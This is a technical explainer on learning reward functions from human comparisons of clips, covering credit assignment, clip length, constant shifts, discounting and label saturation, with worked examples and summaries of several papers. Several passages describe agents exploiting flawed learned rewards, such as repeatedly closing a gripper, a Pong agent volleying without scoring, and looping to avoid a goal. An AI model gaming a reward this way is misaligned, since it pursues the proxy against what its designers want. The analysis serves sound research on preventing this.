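Even if all three assumptions hold, the labels may not be enough to determine which steps made a clip good. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a robot arm has three kinds of step. In step A it closes its gripper on a handle, in step B it pulls, and in step C it does nothing. In the early recordings B always follows A, and the system compares the clip AB with the clip CC. If raters choose AB 88% of the time, the labels fix r(A) + r(B) − 2r(C) at 2. With r(C) set to 0, all of these rewards fit equally well:

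| r(A) | r(B) | Partial return of AB | Partial return of AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 10 |

The choice makes no difference as long as the arm always does both. But during training, the agent may learn to close the gripper repeatedly without pulling. Suppose the true rewards are −1 for A and 3 for B, but the network has learned 2 for A and 0 for B. Over 100 steps, alternating between A and B gives a learned return of 100, while repeating A gives 200. The agent therefore repeats A, and its true return is −100.

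The fitting procedure has no information about the right split. If each kind of step has its own adjustable number and all start at zero, every correction changes r(A) and r(B) by the same amount, so they end up equal. With a neural network, the split also depends on how the steps look. If closing the gripper looks much like doing nothing, most of the credit goes to the pull, whether or not the pull deserves it.

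Cutting the clips at different points solves the problem. From a recording of C, A, B, C, the system can cut the two-step clips CA, AB and BC. Comparing CA with CC gives r(A) − r(C), and subtracting this from the first equation gives r(B) − r(C). One-step clips would also separate A from B, but raters find them hard to understand. Random starting points are useful because a system that always starts its clips at the beginning of a movement loses this information. They help less if raters think ahead, because someone who sees the gripper close may already give it credit for the pull.

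The same subtraction works for longer clips. A 50-step clip and the clip that starts one step later share 49 steps. These cancel, so the partial returns differ only by the first step of the earlier clip and the last step of the later one. A designer should not show raters this pair, because the two videos look almost identical. The difference has to be inferred from many ordinary comparisons that together include both clips.

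When behaviour repeats, comparing clips of a single length may not determine the reward of each step, even if the clips overlap. If a robot alternates between A and B, every two-step clip contains one of each, so comparing these clips can't show which is better. Three-step clips can, because comparing ABA with BAB gives r(A) − r(B). More generally, comparing clips of L steps can't reveal errors in the step rewards that repeat every L steps and sum to zero over each repeat. For a walking robot, clips that last exactly one stride make labels more reliable, but they give no information about which part of a regular stride is good. Using two clip lengths, but keeping both clips in a pair the same length, can provide the missing information.

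Dividing a clip's reward wrongly among its steps sometimes helps the agent. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents on the robot tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned function rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which gave the agents earlier guidance. A reward for closing the gripper can likewise lead an arm to move towards the handle, but it becomes harmful when the agent can collect it without then pulling the handle.

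### How small errors add up

Suppose the network gives 0.01 too much reward to every step in which a robot leans forward. If the robot leans throughout, the error adds 0.5 to the partial return of a 50-step clip and 10 to the return of a 1,000-step episode. This favours leaning over standing straight, whereas an equal error on every step, regardless of posture, would not change the ranking of episodes of equal length.

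The table shows how hard the error is to notice at different lengths. It compares a run where the robot leans with an equally good run where it stands straight, so true preferences are evenly split. The last column estimates how many labels are needed to distinguish an even split from the network's prediction.

| Steps compared | Total error | Predicted share choosing the leaning robot | Labels needed |
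|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 50.2% | 160,000 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 56% | 260 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 62% | 67 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% | a handful |

Comparing a few whole episodes could therefore expose an error that is hard to find with clips, if people can judge such long runs. These labels would show that the network was wrong about the episode, but not which steps caused the error.

Training turns random errors in the learned reward into a consistent bias, because the agent learns to favour actions whose reward is overestimated. If its choices did not depend on the errors, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of only 0.32 over 1,000 steps. But suppose the agent has ten equally good actions at every step, each with its own random error, and learns to take the one with the highest learned reward. The chosen action is then overrated by 0.015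 on average, which adds up to about 15 over 1,000 steps.

### Do agents exploit these errors?

The clearest case so far is the Pong agent trained only on early labels, which kept volleying without trying to score. When raters keep labelling, the agent's new clips show them the error. If a robot arm starts closing its gripper over and over, raters see clips of AA and mark them down. Christiano and colleagues also trained their Atari reward networks on an initial set of labels before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk of the agent irreversibly learning a bad policy from meaningless rewards.

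Offline preference learning does not allow this kind of correction, because the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes and cannot try new behaviour. Raters label a few clips, and the fitted network then assigns a reward to every recorded step. The learning algorithm can combine the beginning of one recorded episode with the end of another, which researchers call stitching. Stitching is useful when the rewards are right, because the combination may be better than any recorded episode.

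*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which learned step rewards lead an algorithm to choose a worse path. An agent starts in state 1 or 2, passes through state 3 or 4, and ends in state 5 or 6. The recordings contain two paths from state 1, 1–3–5 and 1–4–6, and 1–3–5 is the best choice from there. The step from 4 to 5 appears only in a path that starts in state 2. That step's true reward is 2, but the network predicts 3. The path 1–4–5, which combines steps from two recorded paths, then has the highest learned return, so an algorithm that adds up step rewards chooses it.

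The labels do little to prevent this error. Tu and colleagues list four comparisons of complete paths, and the path containing the overrated step wins both times it appears. Raising that step's reward makes the predictions match those labels better. When raters always choose the same side, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the two returns move further apart, so a small set of labels can easily lead to overestimates.

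To limit stitching, Tu and colleagues combined two ways of training a policy. One imitates recorded actions, taking into account the learned return of the whole episode they came from. The other favours the actions with the highest expected return according to the step rewards. Training relies mostly on imitation at first and gradually gives the step rewards more weight, so the policy learns from episodes that went well as a whole before it combines parts of them.

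The new method averaged 82.9 on nine sets of recorded robot movement with labels from crowd workers, where 100 is an expert's score. A standard offline algorithm that used the learned step rewards averaged 73.3, and return-based imitation alone averaged 67.5. Another method that combined imitation with step rewards averaged 78.3. Keeping the weight on step rewards constant, instead of raising it gradually, lowered the new method's average to 79.6.

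These results fit the explanation that agents exploit overrated steps, but they don't test it directly. Tu and colleagues did not count how often the policies took such steps, and some of the scores for competing methods came from other papers. The Pong result is more direct evidence, because the researchers could watch the agent's behaviour and compare it with the true score.

### Adding or averaging the rewards

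A designer could average the step rewards in a clip instead of adding them. This makes almost no difference if all the clips are the same length. With 50-step clips, an average advantage of 0.02 per step adds up to 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that the better clip is preferred. With averaging, the advantage must be 1 per step to give the same probability, so the learned rewards are 50 times as large but rank the clips in the same order. Penalties that keep the network's outputs small will affect these larger rewards more.

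Whether the formula adds or averages a clip's rewards matters when a data set contains pairs of different lengths, even if the two clips in each pair are equally long. Suppose one robot earns 0.04 more per step than another. A formula that adds rewards predicts that 73% of raters prefer the better robot at 25 steps and 88% at 50 steps. A formula that averages them predicts the same percentage at both lengths. Averaging suits raters who notice a percentage difference in speed, while adding suits raters who count points. With labels at two lengths, a designer can check which formula predicts them better. The agent's training adds up the step rewards whichever formula is used.

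### Discounting within a clip

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, for example by 1% per step. The usual formula for comparing clips applies no discount. Christiano and colleagues thought a fixed discount, or one inferred from the labels, would also be reasonable, but they did not test either.

With a discount of 1% per step, the last step of a clip has 79% of the weight of the first if the clip is 25 steps long, but only 37% if it is 100 steps long. If raters don't care about timing, they will rate two 100-step clips as equal when one has a goal at the start and the other has the same goal at the end. The discounted formula fits that label only if the late goal's reward is 2.7 times the early one's. A network whose only input is the current step cannot give the same goal two different rewards, so the formula fits the labels badly.

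A clip also starts at an arbitrary point in the episode, so the same step can come first in one clip and last in another, even though its value to the agent is the same. This is a reason to leave out the discount unless labels show that raters care about timing. For clips of one or two seconds, the discount probably makes little difference.

### Rescaling the learned reward

The size of the learned rewards depends on how consistently people answer. For the same two robots, the fitted returns differ by 1 if 73% of raters prefer the faster one and by 2.9 if 95% do. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes how strongly the learning algorithm reacts to each reward.

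Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Kim and colleagues instead divided the learned rewards by the gap between the highest and lowest returns among the recorded episodes, then multiplied by the maximum episode length. If the returns range from −20 to 30 and episodes last up to 1,000 steps, every reward becomes 20 times as large. An error of 0.01 per step becomes 0.2, but the real differences between rewards grow by the same factor, so the error matters no more than before.

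Errors can matter more when a system combines several reward networks. Tu and colleagues found that the averaged rewards of their networks barely differed between states, which gave the agent little guidance. Rescaling this average made the differences larger but also exaggerated the errors, especially the overestimates. They got better results by rescaling each network's rewards before averaging them, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017. Without this step, the average score on the nine data sets fell from 82.9 to 80.3. With the true reward, however, rescaling made performance significantly worse.

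### Giving some moments more weight

The network in *Preference Transformer* drops two of the assumptions at once. Its reward for a step depends on that step and everything before it in the clip. It also gives each step a weight, which depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. The score of a clip is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\, r_t$$

This is a weighted average, because the weights in Kim and colleagues' network always add up to 1. They call it a weighted sum. A fall lasting a few steps can influence the score as much as all the walking around it.

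In two example clips from a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The researchers also used 300 labels to teach the one-legged Hopper robot a double backflip. A network that scored each step separately failed at this, because a single step doesn't show how many flips the robot has already done.

For the main tests, the researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips (100 steps each) per task. They trained policies offline and averaged the results of eight runs. The table gives expert-normalised scores for mazes and walking, and success rates in percent for robot arms. "Step rewards" is the usual method, and "Memory" is a network that remembers earlier steps but gives them all equal weight.

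| Tasks | Step rewards | Memory | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| Walking robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arms | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The improvement in the mazes is large. On the walking tasks, most of the gap between the Preference Transformer and step rewards comes from one set of Hopper recordings, where they scored 84.5 and 11.6. On the other three sets, they averaged 83.5 and 79.4.

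The maze scores also improved, from 26.3 with step rewards to 50.0, when a synthetic rater added up the true rewards. This rater weighed every step equally, so the improvement can't come from modelling how people weigh remarkable moments. Kim and colleagues think the network used the history to produce rewards that guide the agent better. But the advantage of this kind of network is less certain in other tests, where Tu and colleagues got more stable results from a simple network that judged each step separately than from a transformer.

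The weights also create a mismatch, because they are used when fitting the rewards but not when training the agent. Suppose a robot runs and falls in a 100-step clip. The fall takes one step, with a reward of −4 and a weight of 0.5. The other 99 steps each have a reward of 1 and share the remaining weight. The clip's score is −1.5, so the formula predicts that 82% of raters would prefer a clip with a score of 0 in which the robot stands still. But the plain sum of the rewards is 95 for the clip with the fall and 0 for the clip of standing still, so an agent trained on these rewards would choose to run and fall. Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights during training in future work.

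### Rewards with memory

Early and colleagues keep the addition but let the reward depend on the past. Their network carries a memory, $h$, which it updates at every step:

$$h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t), \qquad \text{return}=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action, and the network learns both the update rule δ and the reward r. In one test, an agent that could observe only its own position had to collect a key before a treasure gave any reward. In another, the agent had to spend time in a charging zone to increase the treasure's value. A reward that depends only on position cannot represent either task. On the key task, the average squared error in predicted returns was 7.8 for a network without memory and 0.4 for the best version overall.

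The agent also needs the network's memory, because it can't decide whether to go to the treasure if it can't tell whether it has the key. Early and colleagues therefore added that memory to the agent's observations. Agents that received the true reward but not this information did poorly.

In these experiments, a program supplied the exact return of each episode instead of human raters comparing clips. An exact return contains much more information than a choice between two clips. The episodes also started with a known memory, whereas a clip may start after the agent has collected the key, so the network has to estimate what happened earlier. Kim and colleagues limited the memory to the clip length by calculating each reward from the last 100 steps, so earlier events have no effect. If the reward depends on older events, the designer needs longer clips or an observation that records those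 events.

### Updating the policy on whole clips

Taranovic and colleagues avoid the problem of splitting credit by using the clip's total to train the policy. Their method, PAWS, first fits a score for each step and adds up the scores within a clip, much like the standard formula. The score represents the quality of a decision, as regret does, rather than the reward it earns. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in a clip the same weight:

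$$\text{weight}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{total score of the clip}}{\lambda}\right)$$

A smaller λ makes the policy concentrate on fewer clips. PAWS sets λ automatically so that a fixed share of the clips, such as 10%, has a real influence.

In the gripper example, suppose the network has learned scores of 5 for A and −3 for B, and λ is 1. If the policy learns from single steps, A gets a weight of 148 and B a weight of 0.05, so the agent copies the grip and almost ignores the pull. PAWS gives both steps a weight of 7.4 because the scores for clip AB add up to 2, and any other pair of scores with that total would give the same weights.

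Taranovic and colleagues tested this on ten robot-arm tasks with 500 synthetic labels on 64-step clips. Policies trained on whole clips succeeded 78% of the time. Policies trained on single-step scores succeeded 63% or 67% of the time, depending on the type of network. The researchers then fitted the scores once, on 64-step clips, and shortened only the clips that they used to update the policy:

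| Steps in each update clip | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% |
| 32 | 75.8% |
| 16 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 64.3% |

The raters' clips were the same in every row, so the decline comes from splitting the totals into smaller pieces. In a separate experiment, the researchers also varied the length of the labelled clips. Training on single-step scores became much less successful as clips grew from one step to about 16, while training on whole clips stayed far more stable. Longer clips came with fewer labels for both methods.

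The researchers also checked whether the policies ranked the actions within a clip in the same order as an expert policy. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.22 for whole-clip updates and 0.05 for single-step updates. Even 0.22 is low, and on one task the correlation was −0.26. Whole-clip training makes the policy depend less on the split between steps, but it doesn't recover that split well.

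The recordings suited this approach because they came from four policies of different skill, so the actions within a clip were usually of similar quality. The researchers expect single-step weights to work better when good and bad actions are mixed at random. If a robot runs well and then falls in the same clip, PAWS gives the mistake that caused the fall the same weight as the good strides before it.

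In a human test, ten people each labelled 50 pairs for two tasks. With their labels, the better version of PAWS opened a door 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best competing method. On a button-pressing task, the best results were 57% and 55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human test did not include single-step versions of PAWS, so only the tests with synthetic labels measure how much whole-clip updates contribute.

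## Episodes of different lengths and the constant that clips leave open

Step rewards that explain every clip label can still rank whole episodes in the wrong order if some episodes last longer than others. The cause is a constant shift, which means adding the same number, c, to every step reward. This raises the partial return of an L-step clip by c × L. When both clips have L steps, the extra amounts cancel:

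$$(R_A + cL) - (R_B + cL) = R_A - R_B$$

The Bradley–Terry formula therefore predicts the same labels before and after the shift. More labels on pairs of equal length can't determine c, because none of them depends on it. Discounting doesn't change this, since both clips still gain the same amount.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change which of two episodes has the higher return, because episodes can differ in length. Suppose a robot on a grid gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Reaching the goal in 3 steps gives a return of −3, which beats wandering for 10 steps at −10. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes these returns to 3 and 10, so wandering now has the higher return, although every comparison of equal-length clips comes out as before. An agent trained on the shifted rewards avoids the goal for as long as it can.

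The fitting procedure settles on a constant for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose each kind of step has its own adjustable number, starting at zero. Each label raises the numbers for one clip by the same total as it lowers those for the other, so the numbers always add up to zero. Now suppose a task has four kinds of step, with an ordinary move worth −1, a goal worth 50 and two kinds of crash worth −50 each. These values add up to −51, so a fit that gets all the differences right must add 12.75 to each. An ordinary move then earns 11.75, so the agent puts off reaching the goal. With only one kind of crash, an ordinary move would earn about −0.67 and the agent would head for the goal. In a neural network, the constant is harder to predict.

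Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can also make an agent less careful. *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes a grid where the short route to the goal takes 5 steps but pushes a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. The safe route takes 7 steps. If the reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for trapping the box and 0 otherwise, the safe route returns 1 and the short route returns 0. Subtracting 1 at every step changes these returns to −6 for the safe route and −5 for the short one, so the agent takes the short route and traps the box.

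### Making every episode last equally long

If every episode lasts T steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds c × T to every episode's return and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking is also unchanged in tasks that never end, for the same reason.

In the grid task, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which route scores higher if every episode lasts 10 steps and the robot waits at the goal once it arrives. With a reward of 0 for waiting, the quick route still earns −3 and wandering −10. Adding 2 to every step, including the waiting steps, raises these totals to 17 and 10, so the gap stays at 7. The reward for waiting is now learned from raters' comparisons between clips of a robot at the goal and clips of a robot still on its way.

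*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* eliminated variable-length episodes. The simulated robot tasks normally end when certain measurements leave an allowed range, for example because the robot has fallen. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game restarted, so play looked like one continuous episode. When the labels were synthetic, the researchers replaced the endings with a penalty in every game except Pong.

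Christiano and colleagues' stated reason was that the end of an episode can give the agent information about the task. If episodes end when the robot falls, a reward network that has learned nothing and outputs 1 at every step can still teach the robot to stay upright, because staying up longer earns more reward. If the network outputs −1 instead, the robot learns to fall as soon as possible. They wanted to test what agents learn from preferences alone, and endings that helped the agent would have made the labels look better than they were.

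They also shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, noting that the labels do not determine where the rewards sit relative to zero. This was harmless in their tasks because the agent saw no endings. In the original grid task, where every step has the same reward, subtracting the average would leave 0 everywhere, so reaching the goal would score the same as wandering. The average also changes as the agent improves. Behaviour that earned slightly more than average early in training may later earn less, which would give the agent a reason to end the episode when it previously had a reason to continue.

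Other researchers have limited the range of the network's outputs or penalised large ones. Each of these methods sets a constant, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that the papers using them do not discuss what the choice assumes about the task. Frye and Feige considered tuning the average by experiment, but objected that a designer would have to repeat the tuning for every task and that trying a bad value can produce dangerous behaviour.

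When episodes no longer end at a failure, raters have to watch what happens afterwards. The 2017 instructions for the pendulum-balancing task included a warning about "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen". Ending each episode when the pendulum fell would have avoided many of those clips.

### Including clips that end early

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes a way to keep episode endings in the clips. The designer sets the reward to zero after an episode ends and includes some clips in which the episode ends before the last step. Zero-reward steps fill the rest of each such clip, so both clips in a pair still have L steps, but adding a constant to the reward changes only the steps before the episode ends.

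Clips A and B are three-step clips from the grid. In clip A, the robot reaches the goal after one step, and two empty steps follow. In clip B, the robot moves for all three steps. The table shows what happens as the constant grows.

| Constant added | Reward per step | Partial return of A | Partial return of B | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 73% |
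| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | +1 | 1 | 3 | 12% |

At −1 per step most raters should choose A, and at +1 most should choose B, so the constant can be inferred from the share of labels for A. If the formula averaged the rewards over only the steps before the episode ended, adding c to every reward would raise both scores by c, and the constant would cancel again.

The researchers call the method imperfect. Setting the reward to zero after an episode ends adds an assumption that did not come from the labels, and raters may not share it. If finishing one delivery frees a van to make another, a rater may value the time after the episode at more than zero.

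They tested the method on 100 random versions of the delivery game, with synthetic labels on three-step clips. When the algorithm assumed partial return, it learned good policies less often if clips that ended early were left out. When it assumed regret, leaving them out made no visible difference, because adding a constant to the reward for each step changes which actions count as mistakes. Walking away from the goal is a mistake if each step earns −1, but entering the goal is a mistake if each step earns +1.

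The effect was much larger with human labels. Without the extra pairs, the partial-return algorithm did worse than random movement. Removing only the pairs with early-ending clips was enough to lower its policy's score to −12.7, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is the best possible, while the regret algorithm still scored 0.999. The delivery game is small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to robots or video games.

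With longer episodes, a designer has to collect early-ending clips on purpose. If episodes last 1,000 steps and 50-step clips can start at any step, about 5% of clips are cut short by the end of the episode, so about 10% of random pairs include at least one. A system that cuts only complete 50-step clips has none. Pairs with a small difference in length are more informative. At −1 per step, a clip that ends after one step beats a full 50-step clip by 49 points, and at −0.2 it still wins by almost 10. Nearly every rater should choose the shorter clip either way, so the label shows little beyond the sign of the step reward. If the shorter clip ends after 48 steps, it wins by 2 points at −1 per step and by 0.4 at −0.2. The expected shares of raters who choose it are then 88% and 60%, which are easy to tell apart.

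### When the agent goes round in circles

An algorithm that assumes raters judge by partial return has a related problem when they judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learned step reward then approximates the negative of each step's regret. If the values are exact, the best action in every state gets 0 and every other action gets less. Training on these values is safe, because the agent can earn the maximum of 0 only by choosing a best action at every step.

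However, equal-length clips determine these values only up to a constant. Suppose every value comes out 0.1 too high. A robot that steps back and forth between two squares, where each move has a regret below 0.1, then gains a little on each round. Without discounting, it can collect an unlimited return by never finishing. Even with a discount of 1% per step, a gain of 0.1 per step forever adds up to 10, compared with about 0.3 for walking three steps to the goal. If the values come out too low instead, every round lowers the return and the agent tries to end the episode, which suits a delivery task but is wrong for a balancing task.

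Knox and colleagues tested this account in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid tasks, using synthetic regret labels and clips of one or two steps. They compared agents trained on the learned values with agents that took the highest-valued action in each state, a choice that adding a constant cannot change. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best total around a loop correctly predicted which would do better. They have not worked out what determines that sign, so a designer can't know it before fitting the rewards. Checking some obvious loops afterwards, such as a robot standing still or walking in a circle, would be an easy precaution.

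In a test on 30 grid tasks, adding clips that end early moved the value of the best action closer to zero, but not exactly to zero. The designer could also subtract the highest value in each state by hand. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it can change the best policy if the raters actually judge by partial return.

Training the policy directly on the labels, without a reward function, also avoids the constant. Frye and Feige did this, starting with one-step clips and lengthening them as the agent improved. A rater may not recognise a good move by itself, but may prefer it after seeing what it leads to. In a plant-watering game with ten-step episodes, the agent received 1,000 labels at each clip length from one to four steps. It came close to the best possible result, although the labelling program's own policy watered only about two plants per episode. That program judged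 every clip without error, so the test doesn't show how well people could guide an agent that outperforms them.

### One-step clips and the discount factor

A discount of 1% per step corresponds to a discount factor, γ, of 0.99. The first reward in a clip is not discounted, and a one-step clip has no other reward, so γ does not affect the comparison. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that labels on one-step clips therefore cannot reveal γ if raters judge by partial return.

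Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now or a reward of 10 after ten steps. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 9.0 and the agent should wait. With γ = 0.9, it is worth only 3.5 and the agent should take the 5. In both cases, labels on single steps show that 10 is better than 5.

Longer clips can reveal the discount by showing the same reward at different times. If a reward of 10 comes in the first step of one clip and the last step of the other, γ = 0.99 predicts that 52% of raters prefer the early reward in two-step clips and 89% in 25-step clips. This works only if raters discount the way the agent should. If they ignore timing, their labels will fit γ = 1 best, even if the task calls for a different discount.

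The best-known use of one-step comparisons is the training of chatbots, where a step is a whole reply. Knox and colleagues point out that developers commonly train on the resulting labels as if γ were 0, even when the conversation continues, and do not explain why. If raters judge by regret, the choice of γ doesn't matter, because their labels already reflect what a reply leads to.

### What labels without errors leave open

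Early-ending clips can fix the constant only if the labels show how large the differences between clips are. A rater who judges by partial return and never errs shows only which clip is better. In the earlier choice between quitting and walking to a goal, that is not enough if the walk is one step longer than the clip. The researchers note that including early-ending clips does not solve this problem.

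Longer clips reduce the problem but don't remove it. Let L be the clip length, and suppose the walk takes L + 1 steps and quitting costs L + 1 points. Walking is better if each step costs less than 1 point. But the rater sees at most L steps of walking, so they prefer walking whenever each step costs less than (L + 1)/L points. The labels therefore wrongly favour walking when a step costs between 1 and 2 points with one-step clips, and between 1 and 1.04 points with 25-step clips.

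### What comparisons of every length would determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what unlimited labels could reveal about a reward function if raters could compare clips of any length, including empty clips and pairs of different lengths. If raters err exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with a known level of error, these labels determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment, with no unknown constant left over.

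An empty clip has a partial return of zero, so comparing it with a single step reveals that step's reward directly. If 27% of raters prefer the step to nothing, its reward is −1. A designer can hardly ask a rater whether one step of walking is better than no video. The closest practical substitute is the zero-reward steps after an episode ends, and Skalse and colleagues also assume that these steps earn no reward.

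Comparing only whole episodes from their starting states determines less about the reward, but still enough to find the best policy. The labels don't rule out a change called potential shaping, which gives every state a number and adds to each step's reward the number of the state it enters minus the number of the state it leaves. With discounting, the number of the state it enters is multiplied by γ. In the grid, if each state's number is minus its distance from the goal and there is no discounting, the reward for a step towards the goal changes from −1 to 0, and the reward for a step away changes from −1 to −2. Over an episode, all the numbers cancel except those of the first and last states. If every episode starts three squares from the goal and ends at the goal, every return rises by 3, so the ranking stays the same.

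Labels without errors determine less about the rewards than labels with Bradley–Terry errors, even with clips of every length. In some tasks, error-free labels determine only the order of the step rewards and whether each is positive, negative or zero. That can be too little information to choose the best policy when outcomes depend on chance, as in the earlier gamble.

These results require unlimited labels and a correct model of how raters err. Skalse and colleagues also leave open what happens when clips have a minimum and a maximum length, as they do when raters watch one- or two-second videos.

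## Calculating the best clip length for a fixed viewing budget

Human raters can give only a limited number of labels, so the clip length should also make good use of their time. One way to calculate the best length, L, is to fix the total number of steps that raters watch, N, and find the L at which the agent learns most. *LEMUR* (2026) fixed the number of labels instead, with clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps. Experiments like this can't show which length is best for a fixed viewing budget, because raters watch more video when the clips are longer.

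### When labels stop showing the size of a difference

Suppose robot A earns exactly 0.1 more than robot B at every step, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The partial returns of two L-step clips then differ by 0.1 × L, so a rater chooses A with probability 0.52 when clips last one step, 0.73 at 10 steps and 0.993 at 50. If A's advantage were 0.12 per step, the probability at 50 steps would be 0.998. Nearly every label for 50-step clips favours A in both cases, so the labels show that A is better but almost nothing about how much better. This saturation happens because the logistic function is so flat at its ends that a large change in the rewards barely changes the labels.

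The size of a difference matters when the agent has to trade one thing for another. For example, whether a faster gait is worth an occasional fall depends on how much raters value the extra speed, not only on whether they prefer it.

After n labels, the estimate of A's advantage has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{L\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

where p is the chance of choosing A. A longer clip increases L, but once p is close to 1 the factor p(1 − p) shrinks faster than L grows. The table shows how many labels it takes to estimate the advantage to within 0.02, or two standard errors. The last column assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

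| Clip length (steps) | Chance of choosing A | Labels needed | Steps watched | Labels needed with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 510 | 10,000 | 660 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 300 | 8,900 | 420 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 230 | 11,000 | 420 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 600 | 60,000 | 5,900 |

A single label is most informative when the partial returns differ by about 2.4, which takes 24 steps here. If the total number of steps watched is fixed, the best difference is about 1.5, which takes 15 steps. Random answers reduce the information from 50-step clips the most. The few labels that favour B would otherwise show how close the robots' returns are, but when some answers are random, most labels for B come from those random answers.

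If A's advantage were 0.01 per step, the best lengths would be ten times as long. So no single length is best for every pair of policies. Clips that suit comparing a good policy with a bad one are too short for comparing two good ones.

### Rating the parts of an episode as good or bad

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analysed saturation for a rater who judges one clip at a time instead of comparing two. They cut an episode of H steps into m clips of equal length. The rater rates each clip good or bad, and the probability of a good rating is the logistic function of the clip's partial return. The rater watches the whole episode whatever m is, so a larger m gives more ratings from the same amount of video.

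They measured learning by cumulative regret, which is the total return the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. (This is a measure of the whole training run, unlike the regret of a clip.) If every step reward lies between −r_max and r_max, the upper bound on their algorithm's cumulative regret contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

The fraction H·r_max/m is the largest partial return a clip can have. When it is large, ratings can become almost all good or almost all bad, and the agent learns little from them.

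Du and colleagues also proved that a better algorithm can't remove this factor. In some tasks, the cumulative regret of any algorithm is at least proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\left(\tfrac12-c_0\right)\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{|S||A|\,m\,K}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and c₀ can be any number between 0 and ½. A small c₀ makes the exponent nearly the same as in the upper bound, but the result then applies only to longer training.

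The table gives the exponential factor when H·r_max is 10. With c₀ set to zero, the last column is this factor times √m, which also appears in the lower bound.

| Clips per episode (m) | Largest partial return | Exponential factor | Factor × √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

Cutting the episode into five clips removes most of the exponential penalty. The last column rises slightly beyond ten clips because halving an already short clip halves its effect on the rating. Each rating then gives about a quarter of the information, and twice as many ratings don't make up for that. The best clip size is one where the largest partial return is about 1, which is similar to the difference of 1.5 found above for comparisons.

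The exponential loss of return also takes a long time to appear. With 9 states, 5 actions, one clip per episode and c₀ = 0.1, the lower bound applies only after about 4 million episodes. In shorter training runs, an agent may not lose enough return for the bound to matter.

### Why ratings saturate sooner than comparisons

The proof of the lower bound uses tasks in which the agent's first action sets the reward for the whole episode. The best action earns r_max at every step, and the others earn slightly less. Suppose the others earn 10% less and H·r_max is 10, so the episode returns are 10 and 9. A rater calls these episodes good with probabilities of 99.995% and 99.988%, which are almost impossible to tell apart. But if the episodes are cut into fifths, the partial returns are 2 and 1.8, and the probabilities are 88% and 86%.

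A rater who compares the two whole episodes chooses the better one 73% of the time, because the choice depends only on the difference of 1 between them. If the rater compares fifths of the episodes instead, the difference is 0.2 and the rater chooses the better one only 55% of the time. For the same viewing time, one comparison of whole episodes gives about four times as much evidence as five comparisons of fifths. Long clips are therefore better for comparisons in this task, even though they work so poorly for ratings.

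A rating works like a comparison with an empty clip, whose partial return is zero, so it saturates whenever the rated clip's return is far from zero. A comparison between two real clips saturates only when their returns differ greatly. A designer who collects comparisons therefore shouldn't use the factor of 148 to decide how finely to cut an episode.

### Numerical scores and unequal clips

Du and colleagues also considered a rater who reports a clip's total reward as a number, with some random error from every step. In this case, the best achievable cumulative regret doesn't depend on m, apart from logarithmic factors. Their upper and lower bounds both grow as √(HK).

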